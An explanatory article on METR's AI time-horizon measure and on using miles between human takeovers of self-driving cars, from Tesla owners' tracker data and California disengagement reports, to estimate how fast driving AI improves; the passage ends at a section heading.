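# Miles between human interventions in self-driving cars as a measure of AI time horizon

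## What a time horizon is and how driving came to be measured by one

The time horizon of an AI system is the length of task that the system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Length is measured in human working time, so a one-hour task is one that takes a skilled person about an hour, however fast the AI works. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published the first such measurements for software work in 2025, and its chart of horizons against release dates is now a standard reference in arguments about the pace of AI progress. A possible counterpart in self-driving is the time a car drives before a human has to take over. METR estimates from Tesla owners' reports that this time is doubling about every 20 months. Software horizons have doubled about every seven months since 2019, and faster in recent years.

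### From timed tasks to a horizon

The method starts with people. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, some of which take a person a second and some more than a day of work. Professionals with about five years' experience on average attempted most of them, and the geometric mean of the successful attempts became the length of the task. For 21 tasks the researchers had to estimate the length themselves. AI agents then tried each task about eight times, and for each agent the researchers fitted a curve that relates its success rate to the logarithm of human time:

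log-odds of success = β × log₂(h / t)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β is a slope that sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the odds are even, so the chance of success is one half.

Take an imaginary agent with a horizon of one hour and a slope of 0.6, a typical value for these tasks. Each doubling of task length then divides its odds of success by about 1.8. For five tasks from the suite the formula gives these predictions:

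| Task | Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Pick out the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds | 99.8% |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute | 97% |
| Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes | 84% |
| Write a script that converts data between two formats | 56 minutes | 51% |
| Rewrite a trading simulator to run much faster on a graphics chip | 8 hours | 14% |

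At a stricter standard of 80% success, this agent's horizon drops to about 12 minutes, in line with the four- to sixfold gap that Kwa and colleagues found between the 50% and 80% horizons of real models. But the threshold hardly affects how fast horizons grow. The 80% horizons doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizons every 207.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation posts its measurements, explains that a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of tasks and not, as readers often assume, how long an AI can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed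 at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. METR also restricts what counts as a long task. A thousand one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could split them up, whereas debugging a complex system for a day is one long task, because each fix exposes the next fault. An eight-hour drive fits neither description neatly, because eight drivers can't split it up and work at the same time, but the seventh hour seldom depends on what the driver learned in the second.

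### The trend in software

The horizon on these tasks rose from two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from 2025. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons and found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

In January 2026 METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days, though the oldest models kept their earlier estimates. It was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The old suite had given 165 and 109 days for those two periods, and METR attributed the change to the new suite's somewhat different mix of task difficulty. All the new figures predate METR's March 2026 correction of an error in its curve fitting.

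By then the models were becoming too capable for METR's tasks to measure well. In January, Cotra had predicted that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Within weeks METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Few tasks in the suite are that long, and METR had timed people on only five of the 31 that take eight hours or more. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

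*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) is the newest update. Drawing on reporting by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, which is between METR's earlier doubling times for the periods since 2023 and since 2024. Most of the human completion times in the new task suite are estimates.

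The estimated growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than the estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human completion times through the whole calculation, including failed attempts and tasks that nobody had completed. No variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were off by as much as people differ from one another.

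A subtler problem with counting doublings is that some may be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, and estimated the shape of the curve from the data instead. The resulting curve is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so advancing from three minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than advancing from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If doublings differ in difficulty even on a single scale, a doubling in software may not be equivalent to a doubling on the road.

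### Why METR looked beyond software

Everything so far concerns software, and AI ability is notoriously uneven across kinds of task. Computers beat the best humans at chess in 1997, at Go in 2016, and at poker between 2017 and 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, therefore examined whether software was an outlier in how long its horizons were or how fast they grew.

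METR selected nine existing benchmarks for which it could estimate how long the tasks take people and for which many leading models had public scores, and it ran almost no new experiments. Where results were available by task or by difficulty level, it fitted both the horizon and the slope. Many leaderboards publish only one overall percentage, which isn't enough to determine both. For those, METR assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its own software tasks, and solved for the horizon. METR checked this method on those software tasks and got horizons within a factor of two of the original ones, and usually within 25%.

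The human times varied in quality. For GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, they came from experts' annotations. For OSWorld, where an agent operates a desktop computer by looking at the screen, METR used the length of recorded demonstrations. For the MATH problem set, Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 questions and got 24 right. For the programming problems in LiveCodeBench, he used his own rough times from preparing for job interviews. METR therefore describes any single benchmark's result as fairly noisy and puts more weight on the overall pattern.

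| Domain | 50% horizon, early to mid-2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions, maths contests, competitive programming | 50 to 200 minutes or more | doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer or a web browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar rates |
| Driving (Tesla) | the driving time before a takeover, a different kind of measurement | about 0.6 doublings a year |

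Software was not an outlier among intellectual tasks. The time horizon for computer use lagged by about two years but was growing at much the same pace. Part of the lag may have come from clicking in the wrong place, which was involved in three quarters of the failures the OSWorld researchers sampled. METR did not see clearly slower-than-exponential growth in any domain. The time horizon for driving also grew exponentially, but much more slowly.

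A time horizon makes sense only where longer tasks are harder. METR concluded that length was a poor guide to difficulty in tests of video understanding, and left them out of its main comparison. This is probably because a question about a long film needs no more steps than one about a short clip. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on clips under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Taken literally, that decline puts the 50% point beyond 1,000 minutes of video. Longer drives, by contrast, are harder almost by definition, because every extra mile is another chance for something to go wrong.

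Driving was also the only domain in the study that METR did not take from a benchmark. Its figures come from cars on public roads, in whatever weather and traffic their owners met. Benchmark tasks are easy to run and score, which makes them easy to train on, and METR expected them to be easier than real work in the same field. It could not tell whether time horizons on the two differed by a fixed multiple or grew at different rates. There is now some evidence that the gap is large. Faisal reports a calculation by the investor Ramez Naam from data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published on real tasks. At 80% success, the horizons were about 16 minutes and nine minutes, while extrapolations from METR's chart were 41 and 33 times higher. Naam also found that the gap was widening. If that holds up, some of the difference between the driving and software trends may come from comparing public-road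 data with benchmark results, and not from driving being especially hard for AI.

### Disengagements, failures and levels of automation

Because a self-driving car has no list of tasks to pass or fail, METR counted an hour of driving without a disengagement as success at an hour-long task. A disengagement is the end of automated driving, either because the system hands back control or because a human takes it. The term covers both a driver who brakes hard because the car is about to run a red light and one who takes the wheel because the car has missed the lane for an exit. Tesla owners' reports and California's official records use different definitions, so a count means little unless the reader knows which definition was used.

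These counts are used to calculate the mean time between failures (MTBF), a standard quantity in reliability engineering, which is total driving time divided by the number of failures. A fleet that drives 1,000 hours with 200 disengagements has an MTBF of five hours. Driving data usually give the mean distance between failures instead, which is miles driven divided by the number of failures. The driving horizon is the driving time over which the car has a 50% chance of needing no intervention, and METR calculates it by multiplying the MTBF by about 0.69.

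Driving is easier to measure than software in one respect. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than a project's own maintainers to fix the same problems, so a software horizon depends heavily on who is timed. Two competent drivers take about the same time on the same route, and so does a self-driving car.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5 according to how the human and the system divide the driving. At Level 2, the system controls steering and speed together, but the human must watch the road at all times and step in without waiting for a warning. Tesla's FSD (Supervised), the system behind METR's figure, is driver assistance at this level. At Level 4, the system does all of the driving within set limits, such as a particular city or certain weather, and must bring the car to a safe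 state by itself when something fails. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, operates at this level.

At Level 2, drivers often disengage the system because they think the car is about to do something wrong, or merely something annoying, so a cautious owner disengages more often than a relaxed one in the same car. At Level 4 there may be no driver aboard, so researchers have to count other events, such as crashes or calls for remote assistance. METR regarded this as a bigger weakness of its driving estimate than any bias in the Tesla reports. Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla but did not publish the data needed for the calculation. The figure of 0.6 doublings a year therefore describes Tesla's driver-assistance product and may not describe the best self-driving available.

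### The steps of the measurement

Turning road records into a growth rate that one can set beside the software trend takes four steps.

1. Choose the records, and with them a definition of failure. METR used average distances between disengagements from the Tesla FSD Tracker, a website that combines surveys with data from two third-party apps, and discarded software versions with few city or highway miles.
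2. Convert distance into time and time into a horizon. METR assumed 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways, and gave the two kinds of road equal weight.
3. Fit a trend. On a plot of the base-2 logarithm of the horizon against release date, the slope of a straight line is the number of doublings per year. A slope of 0.6 means one doubling every 20 months (12 divided by 0.6).
4. Compare the result with software over the same stretch of calendar time. In 20 months a horizon that doubles every 131 days, METR's rate for software since 2023, grows about 25-fold, while the Tesla horizon grows twofold.

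## Taking the data from Tesla owners' reports

The Tesla FSD Tracker that METR used, also known as the FSD Community Tracker, is a public website where volunteer Tesla owners log instances when they have to take over from FSD (Supervised). Its sample is small and self-selected, but no better public record exists of how far the system drives between takeovers. In the tracker's June 2026 figures, the newest software averaged about 1,750 miles per critical disengagement, up from 128 miles for a version from 2022. Figures for single versions are much less reliable than this long-term rise. One version appeared to reach 9,263 miles per critical disengagement in late 2025, but the figure for its successor was only 1,642.

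### How owners log a drive

Elias Martinez, a former US Marine and one of the earliest testers of FSD, runs the site, and a Canadian Tesla driver helped him develop it. According to *‘Elon is gambling’* (Hetzner, 2025), the tester records each problem on the car's touchscreen as it happens, the car stores the record, and the tester uploads it later. Every week the site names its top contributors, which has turned logging into a friendly competition.

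A disengagement, on the tracker's definition, is a takeover that the driver had to make. The driver may steer because the car is drifting out of its lane, brake because it is slowing too late, or press the accelerator because it has braked hard for nothing and the car behind is about to hit it. The tester then sorts the event into one of these categories:

| Category | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
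| Critical disengagement | Takeover for safety | Avoiding a crash, a run red light or stop sign, driving on the wrong side of the road |
| Non-critical disengagement | Takeover for any other reason | Wrong lane, courtesy to another driver, trouble merging |
| Intervention | A nudge that leaves the system driving | Light tap on the accelerator, changing the speed with the scroll wheel, using the turn signal |

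Some takeovers are easy to classify. In August 2026 a driver using v14.3.7, then the latest version, said the car had failed to stop at an active railway crossing and nearly drove into a train (Lambert 2026, *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much*). A takeover there is clearly critical. But a car that swerves late for an exit is in the wrong lane and may also be unsafe, so two testers could reasonably classify that takeover differently.

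The tracker uses "intervention" for something milder than a disengagement, while Tesla and most journalists use it for a takeover. So when Elon Musk or a news report quotes the tracker's "miles per critical intervention", the figure is what the tracker calls miles per critical disengagement.

### Miles per critical disengagement by version

The figures below come from the tracker as it stood in June 2026. The first two rows each cover a single build, and each of the other rows combines all builds of a version.

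| Version | Year of release | Miles per critical disengagement, all roads | City miles only | Drives with a critical disengagement | Drives with any disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.12.2 | 2022 | 128 | – | – | – |
| 11.4.4 | 2023 | 208 | – | – | – |
| 12.3 | 2024 | 177 | 121 | 7.8% | 43.0% |
| 12.5 | 2024 | 273 | 129 | 6.8% | 26.0% |
| 13.2 | 2024 | 444 | 217 | 3.5% | 19.8% |
| 14.1 | 2025 | 9,263 | 4,109 | 0.2% | 15.9% |
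| 14.2 | 2025 | 1,642 | 696 | 1.1% | 16.9% |
| 14.3 | 2026 | 1,750 | 853 | 1.0% | 35.5% |

The choice between critical and all disengagements can reverse the trend. Between v12.5 and v14.3, the distance per critical disengagement rose more than sixfold, but the share of drives with any disengagement also rose, from 26% to 35.5%. Much of that rise came from one build, v14.3.2, which owners said braked needlessly and failed at navigation, and the next build did better. Critical disengagements are the right count for measuring how long the car drives before it does something dangerous, while all disengagements are the right count for how long it drives before a person has to do anything at all. By the second measure, v14.3 was worse than software from 2024.

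Highway figures are scarcer. In January 2025 Musk posted that highway miles per critical disengagement had risen from 85 on v12.5 to 724 on v13.2, which he called "exponential improvement". *Elon Musk praises the ‘exponential improvement’ he’s seeing in Tesla’s full self-driving* (Hetzner, 2025) pointed out that many of the v12.5 miles came from builds that still used hand-written rules on highways. Tesla replaced those rules with a neural network at the end of September 2024, and the improvement measured from then was much closer to linear.

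Martinez gave Hetzner city figures of 40 miles for v13.2 and 21 for v12.5, far below the 217 and 129 in the table. The lower figures may include non-critical disengagements. Roughly one disengagement in five or six was critical on v13.2, so counting all of them would give about 40 city miles per disengagement. But the same calculation for v12.5 gives about 34 miles, not 21, so including non-critical disengagements would explain only part of the discrepancy.

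Subtracting city driving from the total doesn't reliably recover the missing highway figures either, because the result depends heavily on the assumed share of miles driven off the highway. If that share was 37% for the tracker's miles on v14.2, as it was for Tesla's North American fleet in 2025, the table would imply about 8,000 highway miles per critical disengagement. If it was 42%, the table would imply more than 100,000.

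### What Tesla publishes and withholds

Tesla has the data to settle most of this. Its cars record when drivers take over, and since 2026 a screen prompt has let drivers pick a reason afterwards, according to the release notes in Tessie's *Version 2026.26.6.5*. Owners in North America with the newer onboard computer, HW4, drove 1.9 billion miles on FSD in 2025, according to Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier of evidence for European regulators. The tracker had about 40,000 miles for v13.2.9, the main version of mid-2025.

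Tesla publishes cumulative mileage and collision rates, and the European dossier breaks both down by type of road. It publishes much less about how often drivers take over. In monthly updates from September 2024, it promised improvements in miles between disengagements, such as a fourfold gain, but never gave the starting figure. It stopped the updates after two months. In mid-2025, Electrek complained in *Tesla self-driving videos don’t do anything, give us the data* that Tesla had still not released any figure for miles between disengagements.

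That may have changed. *Tesla FSD Crosses 14 Billion Miles*, a post by the Tesla accessories seller Basenor, reports that on 10 August 2026 Tesla cited more than 25,000 miles between driver interventions. The post doesn't define an intervention or give the road mix or method. The figure is about 14 times the tracker's figure for v14.3, but without a definition it can't be added to a trend based on the tracker's data.

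Musk has twice shared the tracker's results approvingly, and Electrek infers that they are in the right range. This is weak evidence because he had an incentive to share a flattering chart, but sharing it would have been odd if it differed greatly from Tesla's internal figures.

### How much of a figure is chance

Even a perfectly honest log gives an uncertain rate, because critical disengagements are rare. If they occur independently at a steady rate, the number in a given distance follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. Its standard deviation is the square root of the expected count. In July 2025 the tracker showed one critical disengagement about every 340 miles on v13.2.9, over roughly 40,000 miles:

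- Expected count: 40,000 / 340 ≈ 118 events
- Standard deviation: √118 ≈ 10.9 events
- 95% interval for the count: 118 ± 1.96 × 10.9, or about 97 to 139 events
- 95% interval for the distance: 40,000 / 139 to 40,000 / 97, or about 290 to 410 miles per event

The count is uncertain by about ±18%. The relative error is about 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of events, so 100 events give an error of 20% and 400 give 10%. A better car has fewer events per mile, so it must be driven farther to reach the same precision. At 1,750 miles per event, the same 40,000 miles yield only 23 events and an error of about 41%. Reducing the error to 18% would take more than 200,000 miles.

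Electrek noted that the other v13.2 builds had averaged over 500 miles between events in more than 50,000 miles of driving, and concluded that the system was getting worse. The ratio of the two groups' event rates is about 1.5. With about 100 events in one group and 118 in the other, the 95% interval for that ratio is 1.1 to 1.9. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, but the drivers or their routes may have changed rather than the software.

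The true uncertainty is wider than the formula gives, because the events aren't fully independent. If the car handles one junction on a tester's commute badly, the tester may log the same failure every morning. The tracker uses such repeats to estimate whether Tesla has fixed an issue, treating reports of the same type within 110 metres of each other as one issue.

When a log contains no events, the square root is useless, but one can still bound the rate. If the true rate is r events per mile, the chance of seeing none in m miles is e^(−rm). This falls to 5% when rm is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/m. Testers in Nevada had logged 21,363 miles without a critical disengagement by June 2026, which rules out rates above about one per 7,100 miles there. Tennessee's 5,021 miles without one rule out only rates above about one per 1,700 miles, so Tennessee may be no better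 than average.

This rule assumes that nobody chose the stretch of driving because it had no interventions. *This Tesla Drove Itself For 20K Miles With Zero Human Intervention Involved* (Richman, 2026) reports the record of David Moss, a lidar salesman from Washington state. Tesla had already publicised his first 12,000 miles in *A Cross Country Trip with Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* (2026). If we ignored this selection, 20,000 miles without an intervention would put the rate below one event per 6,700 miles. But at the tracker's average of one critical disengagement per 1,750 miles, about one driver in 90,000 would cover 20,000 miles without one by luck, and more than a million people use FSD. Moss also avoided non-critical takeovers, which is much harder, so luck alone probably doesn't explain his record. His roads, or his willingness to let the car carry on, probably also differ from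 the average tester's.

### The v14 peak and fall

In October 2025 Tesla began to release v14, its first major update in about a year. Late that month Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v14 disappoints with hallucinations, brake stabbing, and speeding* reported 732 miles per critical disengagement in just over 4,000 miles of logged driving, which implies about six events. With so few events, the exact Poisson limits run from about 340 to 2,000 miles, so this early figure was compatible with either no improvement over v13 or a fivefold one.

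By 9 December, Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving statistic impresses Wall Street firm* had reported a jump from 441 miles to over 9,200 with v14.1. Alexander Potter, an analyst at the investment bank Piper Sandler, took this as a sign that Tesla was "very close" to driving without supervision. The figure fell sharply after v14.2 reached more owners.

Accounts of the drop disagree because they mix two measures, miles on all roads and miles in cities. The 9,263 miles are for all roads. The 4,109 miles that other reports give as the peak are the city figure for the same version, so references to "9,300 city miles" are mistaken. The later figure of 809 is also for city miles. It was an early reading for v14.2, and by June 2026 that version's figure was 696. On either measure, the distance fell by a factor of five to six.

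The peak is hard to reconcile with the October report. If v14.1 averaged one critical takeover every 9,263 miles, the chance of six or more in the first 4,400 miles would be about one in 100,000. Either the later v14.1 builds were far better than the first, or the tracker was no longer counting the same set of drives.

An influx of new users, worse software, or a peak calculated from too few events could plausibly explain the fall. The tracker's records provide some evidence on all three, but it is less conclusive than it first appears.

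Only early-access testers had v14.1, but Tesla released v14.2 to all North American cars with HW4, about 1.5 million, with a 30-day free trial. Drivers new to the software may take over more readily. The tracker can exclude testers with fewer than 50 miles, but doing so changes the share of drives without a critical disengagement by at most half a percentage point for any version, so new users don't seem to have affected the results much.

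Half a point is a large difference, however, when failures occur on about 1% of drives. For v14.1, 99.8% of drives have no critical disengagement if light contributors are excluded and 99.4% if they are included, so including them triples the failure rate from 0.2% to 0.6%. The tracker's drives average about 18 miles, so at a 0.6% failure rate the peak would have been around 3,000 miles instead of 9,263. Much of the collapse therefore depends on excluding light contributors. This filter is also a poor test of inexperience, since someone on a free trial can pass the 50-mile threshold in a day or two.

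The best test of whether the software got worse would follow the same drivers from one version to the next. Only 17 of the 387 testers in the database have usable figures for both v13 and v14. The tracker gives no usable rate for a tester who had no critical disengagements on a version, which is the case for 76% of the tester records for v14. Among the 17, the share of drives without a critical disengagement rose by an average of 1.6 percentage points, and 12 did at least as well on v14 as on v13.

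Coin tosses would give 12 or more heads out of 17 about 7% of the time, so this is weak evidence of improvement. A bigger problem is that requiring a critical disengagement on both versions excludes the drivers for whom v14 worked best, and also anyone whose first critical disengagement came with v14. The test also compares v13 with v14 as a whole, while the fall happened within v14. It would still show an improvement if the software got much worse between v14.1 and v14.2 but stayed better than v13.

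The share of drives with a critical disengagement rose from 0.2% to 1.1%, the same five- to sixfold deterioration. The change looks small as a share of drives without one, which "barely moved", from 99.8% to 98.9%.

Early figures for a new version usually rest on a handful of events, so they can be far off. But chance alone could explain the fall from v14.1's peak of 9,263 miles per critical disengagement to the later figure for v14.2 only if the peak rested on a single event. The peak's 95% interval would then start at about 1,660 miles, close to the v14.2 figure. With two events in twice the distance, it would start at about 2,600 miles, and Electrek's figures imply about six events by late October. The tracker data also give a 95% interval of 9,138 to 9,388 miles for v14.1. This can't be a sampling interval for the rate, because an interval that narrow would require some 20,000 critical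 disengagements over nearly 200 million miles.

The most likely explanation is a combination of an unrepresentative group of early testers, a filter that removed some of their failures, and some luck. The software may have become modestly worse, but the monthly figures for all versions together show nothing close to a collapse at the time. The share of drives with a critical disengagement fell from 4.3% in October 2025 to 0.8% in December, as owners moved from v13 to v14, and was 1.8% the following May.

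The later v14 versions are a safer basis for estimating the trend than the v14.1 peak. They go 1,642 to 1,750 miles between interventions, about four times as far as v13.2. Using the v14.1 peak would raise that to 21 times.

### Biases that change over time

More miles would reduce the sampling error but not the biases. A bias distorts the doubling time only if it changes over time. If testers always report twice the distance that an average owner would, every point on the trend is twice as high as it should be, but the doubling time is unaffected. If the exaggeration grows from year to year, the trend shows progress that didn't happen.

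Self-selection most obviously affects the level. People who log their drives for a public ranking are enthusiasts, and a few hundred of them can't represent the whole fleet. The average also depends on where they live. In June 2026 the tracker showed 2,524 miles per critical disengagement in Texas and 345 in California. If a few busy contributors moved between such places or stopped logging drives, the national average could shift with no change in the car.

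Owners also choose where to switch the system on. According to Tesla, 63% of FSD miles in North America in 2025 were on highways, compared with 46% of manually driven miles in Teslas with modern safety features. The company acknowledges that its fleet comparisons don't control for traffic, weather, time of day or how difficult the situation was, all of which may influence when drivers use FSD.

This bias has been shrinking, which makes progress look slower than it is. The highway share was 73% in early 2024. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) finds that the city share in Tesla's own safety reports rose from 36% in November 2025 to 42% in October 2026. A car that needs a critical takeover every 200 miles in the city and every 1,000 on the highway would average about 480 miles between takeovers at the early-2024 city share of 27%, but about 370 at 42%, with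 the same software. METR avoids this error by always weighting city and highway equally, but that doesn't help if owners also start using the system on harder city streets.

Drivers' caution lowers the figure. A critical disengagement reflects what the driver feared the car would do, and once the driver takes over, no one can observe what it would have done. Tesla reports one major collision per 5.3 million miles under FSD (Supervised), according to Electrek, so the tracker's rate implies about 3,000 critical disengagements for each major collision. Some of those takeovers prevented a crash and many were probably unnecessary, but no one can tell from the log which were which.

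Drivers are also likely to become less cautious as they come to trust the system, and this is the most worrying bias for a growth rate. A driver who has watched the car handle a junction a hundred times will wait longer before braking. Teslarati reported Musk's statement that v14.2 was less restrictive about drivers looking at their phones, and a driver who isn't watching can't take over early. Since May 2026, cars with v14.3.3 have shown a live count of miles since the last intervention, along with the driver's longest streak (TeslaOracle, 2026). Some drivers will surely hesitate to end a long streak. If habits like these halved the number of takeovers for the same driving, they would add one doubling to the trend, equal to 20 months of progress at METR's rate.

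Hardware changes, by contrast, bring real improvement. When v13 came out, it ran only on cars with HW4, and owners of older HW3 cars had to wait. The change from v12.5 to v13.2 therefore reflects both the new software and the absence of HW3 cars from the newer figures. It fairly measures how much Tesla's best product improved, but overstates how much the software update improved any one car.

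## Taking the data from California's disengagement reports

From 2014 until April 2026, California made companies that tested self-driving cars on its public roads report every disengagement that met a legal definition. The rule exempted Tesla's FSD (Supervised) but covered Waymo, the leading company, so the reports are the best public record of how far Waymo's test cars drove between failures. Waymo averaged 1,244 miles per disengagement in 2015, 29,945 in 2020 and 19,234 in 2025. Despite the drop after 2020, the cars probably didn't get worse. Waymo moved its testing to harder streets, and the reports never included its commercial service, which drove most of its miles.

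### What companies had to report

The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the testing permits and collected the reports. Under its rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, a deactivation of autonomous mode counted as a disengagement if the technology detected a failure in itself or if safe operation required the safety driver to take control immediately. The safety driver sits at the wheel of a test car, ready to take over. In a car with nobody at the wheel, a deactivation counted if the safety of the car, its occupants or the public required it.

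California's definition of a disengagement is close to the Tesla tracker's "critical disengagement", but California also counted the times a car handed back control because it had detected a fault, such as a broken wire, even if nobody was in danger.

Companies filed their reports by 1 January, covering the 12 months to the end of November. Under the rule's later wording, they gave the type of road for each disengagement, the cause in plain language, and who had ended the automated driving: the system, the safety driver, a remote operator or a passenger. They also listed how many autonomous miles each car drove each month, but not on what kind of road. The reports therefore show that 12 of Waymo's 124 disengagements in 2016 happened on highways, but not how many highway miles its cars drove between them.

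The disengagement reports leave out most takeovers. Waymo (2016) told the DMV that its cars left autonomous mode many thousands of times a year, mostly for routine reasons. Its safety drivers took over to make the ride smoother, to help traffic flow, or because they had any doubt about continuing in autonomous mode. Waymo replayed these takeovers in a simulator to predict what the car and everyone around it would have done if the driver had not taken over. It could run thousands of variations with slightly different timings and speeds.

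The simulator can partly show which takeovers prevented a crash, which the Tesla tracker can't, but the company makes that judgment. The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024) pointed out that when a simulation shows the car would have coped, some companies may report the takeover and others may not.

The rule also did not require companies to report driving on private roads, in other states, in simulation, or under a deployment permit (the permit for a commercial service), according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). Systems below Level 3 were also exempt. Tesla held a testing permit, but its driver-assistance system is Level 2, and the company's only reported autonomous driving in 2019 was a 12-mile trip around its headquarters, according to Claims Journal.

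### The yearly figures

The table shows miles per disengagement for Waymo, Cruise (which belonged to General Motors), Zoox (which belongs to Amazon) and Nuro (Uber's robotaxi partner). Each figure covers the 12 months ending in November, except Waymo's 2015 figure, which covers 14 months.

| Year | Waymo test miles | Waymo disengagements | Waymo | Cruise | Zoox | Nuro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
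| 2015 | 424,331 | 341 | 1,244 | – | – | – |
| 2016 | 635,868 | 124 | 5,128 | – | – | – |
| 2017 | 352,545 | 63 | 5,596 | 1,214 | 160 | – |
| 2018 | 1.2 million | about 110 | 11,017 | about 5,200 | 1,923 | about 1,030 |
| 2019 | 1.4 million | about 110 | 13,219 | 12,221 | 1,596 | 2,022 |
| 2020 | 628,839 | 21 | 29,945 | 28,520 | 1,627 | 5,034 |
| 2021 | 2.3 million | 292 | about 8,000 | about 41,700 | – | – |
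| 2022 | – | – | 17,060 | 95,901 | 26,292 | – |
| 2023 | 3,669,962 | 212 | 17,311 | none reported | 177,602 | – |
| 2024 | – | – | below 19,234 | – | below 60,682 | 2,044 |
| 2025 | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 | – | 60,682 | 646 |

Waymo's 2016 filing supplies its first two rows, and Waymo published the 2018 figure on its blog. The other figures come from accounts of the state's files:

- 2017: The Robot Report, a trade publication.
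- 2018: Hawkins, in *California's self-driving car reports are imperfect, but they're better than nothing*, for Nuro. Cruise's figure follows from Claims Journal's report that it rose 134% the next year.
- 2019 and 2020: Crowe (2021), in *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*.
- 2021: Choi, in *California DMV Stats Reveal Autonomous Driving Safety Efforts*.
- 2022, and Zoox in 2018: the chip company EnSilica's *Want to see how fast autonomous vehicle ASICs have improved*.
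- 2023: The Robot Report.
- 2024 and 2025: Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*. It reports that Waymo and Zoox both improved in 2025, which puts an upper limit on their 2024 figures.

The DMV removes reports from its website after two years and sends them out on request. Tan (2022) archived the original files available by then in *04 CA DMV Mileage and Disengagement Reports*, so anyone can check the earlier rows.

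Much of Waymo's early improvement came from a drop in the failures the system detected, which had little to do with how well the cars drove. In 2015 the system detected a failure and handed back control 0.64 times per 1,000 miles, while drivers took over for safety 0.16 times. A year later the rates were 0.07 and 0.13. The distance per disengagement of either kind had quadrupled, but the distance per driver takeover had risen only from about 6,250 miles to 7,700.

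In 2023, drivers initiated 191 of Waymo's 212 disengagements, or one takeover per 19,200 miles. Between 2015 and 2023, miles per disengagement rose 14-fold, but miles per driver takeover rose only threefold. Tesla owners log takeovers, so the threefold rise is the fairer comparison with the tracker. Starting the series in 2016 avoids most of this discrepancy.

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) cites the same state reports but gives conflicting figures for Waymo: 36,908 miles per disengagement in 2021, 48,712 in 2022 and 59,996 in 2023. Its 2023 mileages for Waymo and Cruise add up to 9.2 million, but all companies together reported only 9.07 million test miles. It also lists 54 disengagements for Cruise in a year when Cruise reported none.

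Part of the error probably comes from the paper's figure of 7.14 million miles for Waymo in 2023, which matches the mileage in a study of Waymo's driverless service that the paper discusses later. The mistake matters because the paper's table shows Waymo's distance between interventions doubling from 2020 to 2023, when it fell by 42%.

### San Francisco and the 2021 fall

At its 2020 rate, Waymo would have had about 77 disengagements over its 2.3 million test miles in 2021. It reported 292, so chance can't explain the fall in miles per disengagement.

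James Jeffs, an analyst at the research firm IDTechEx whom Choi quotes, attributed the change to more driving in San Francisco. Waymo had done much of its earlier testing in suburbs such as Mountain View, and in 2021 it drove far more among the city's dense traffic, cyclists and pedestrians. Waymo attributed the change to the introduction of a new vehicle, according to a Verge article copied on techyes. Both may have contributed, but the totals don't show how much each did.

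Cruise's record supports the San Francisco explanation. Cruise did all its California testing in the city, and Waymo's 8,000 miles per disengagement in 2021 falls between Cruise's figures for 2018 and 2019. Cruise's figure rose by almost half in 2021, so the city's streets had not become harder for everyone that year.

The 2020 peak is also uncertain because it is based on 21 disengagements, giving a 95% interval of about 19,600 to 48,400 miles per disengagement. The pandemic had interrupted testing, and emptier roads may have made disengagements less frequent. Waymo's disengagement rate in 2025 was about 1.6 times its 2020 rate, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.0 to 2.5, so chance could just about explain the whole difference.

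### Success removes miles from the count

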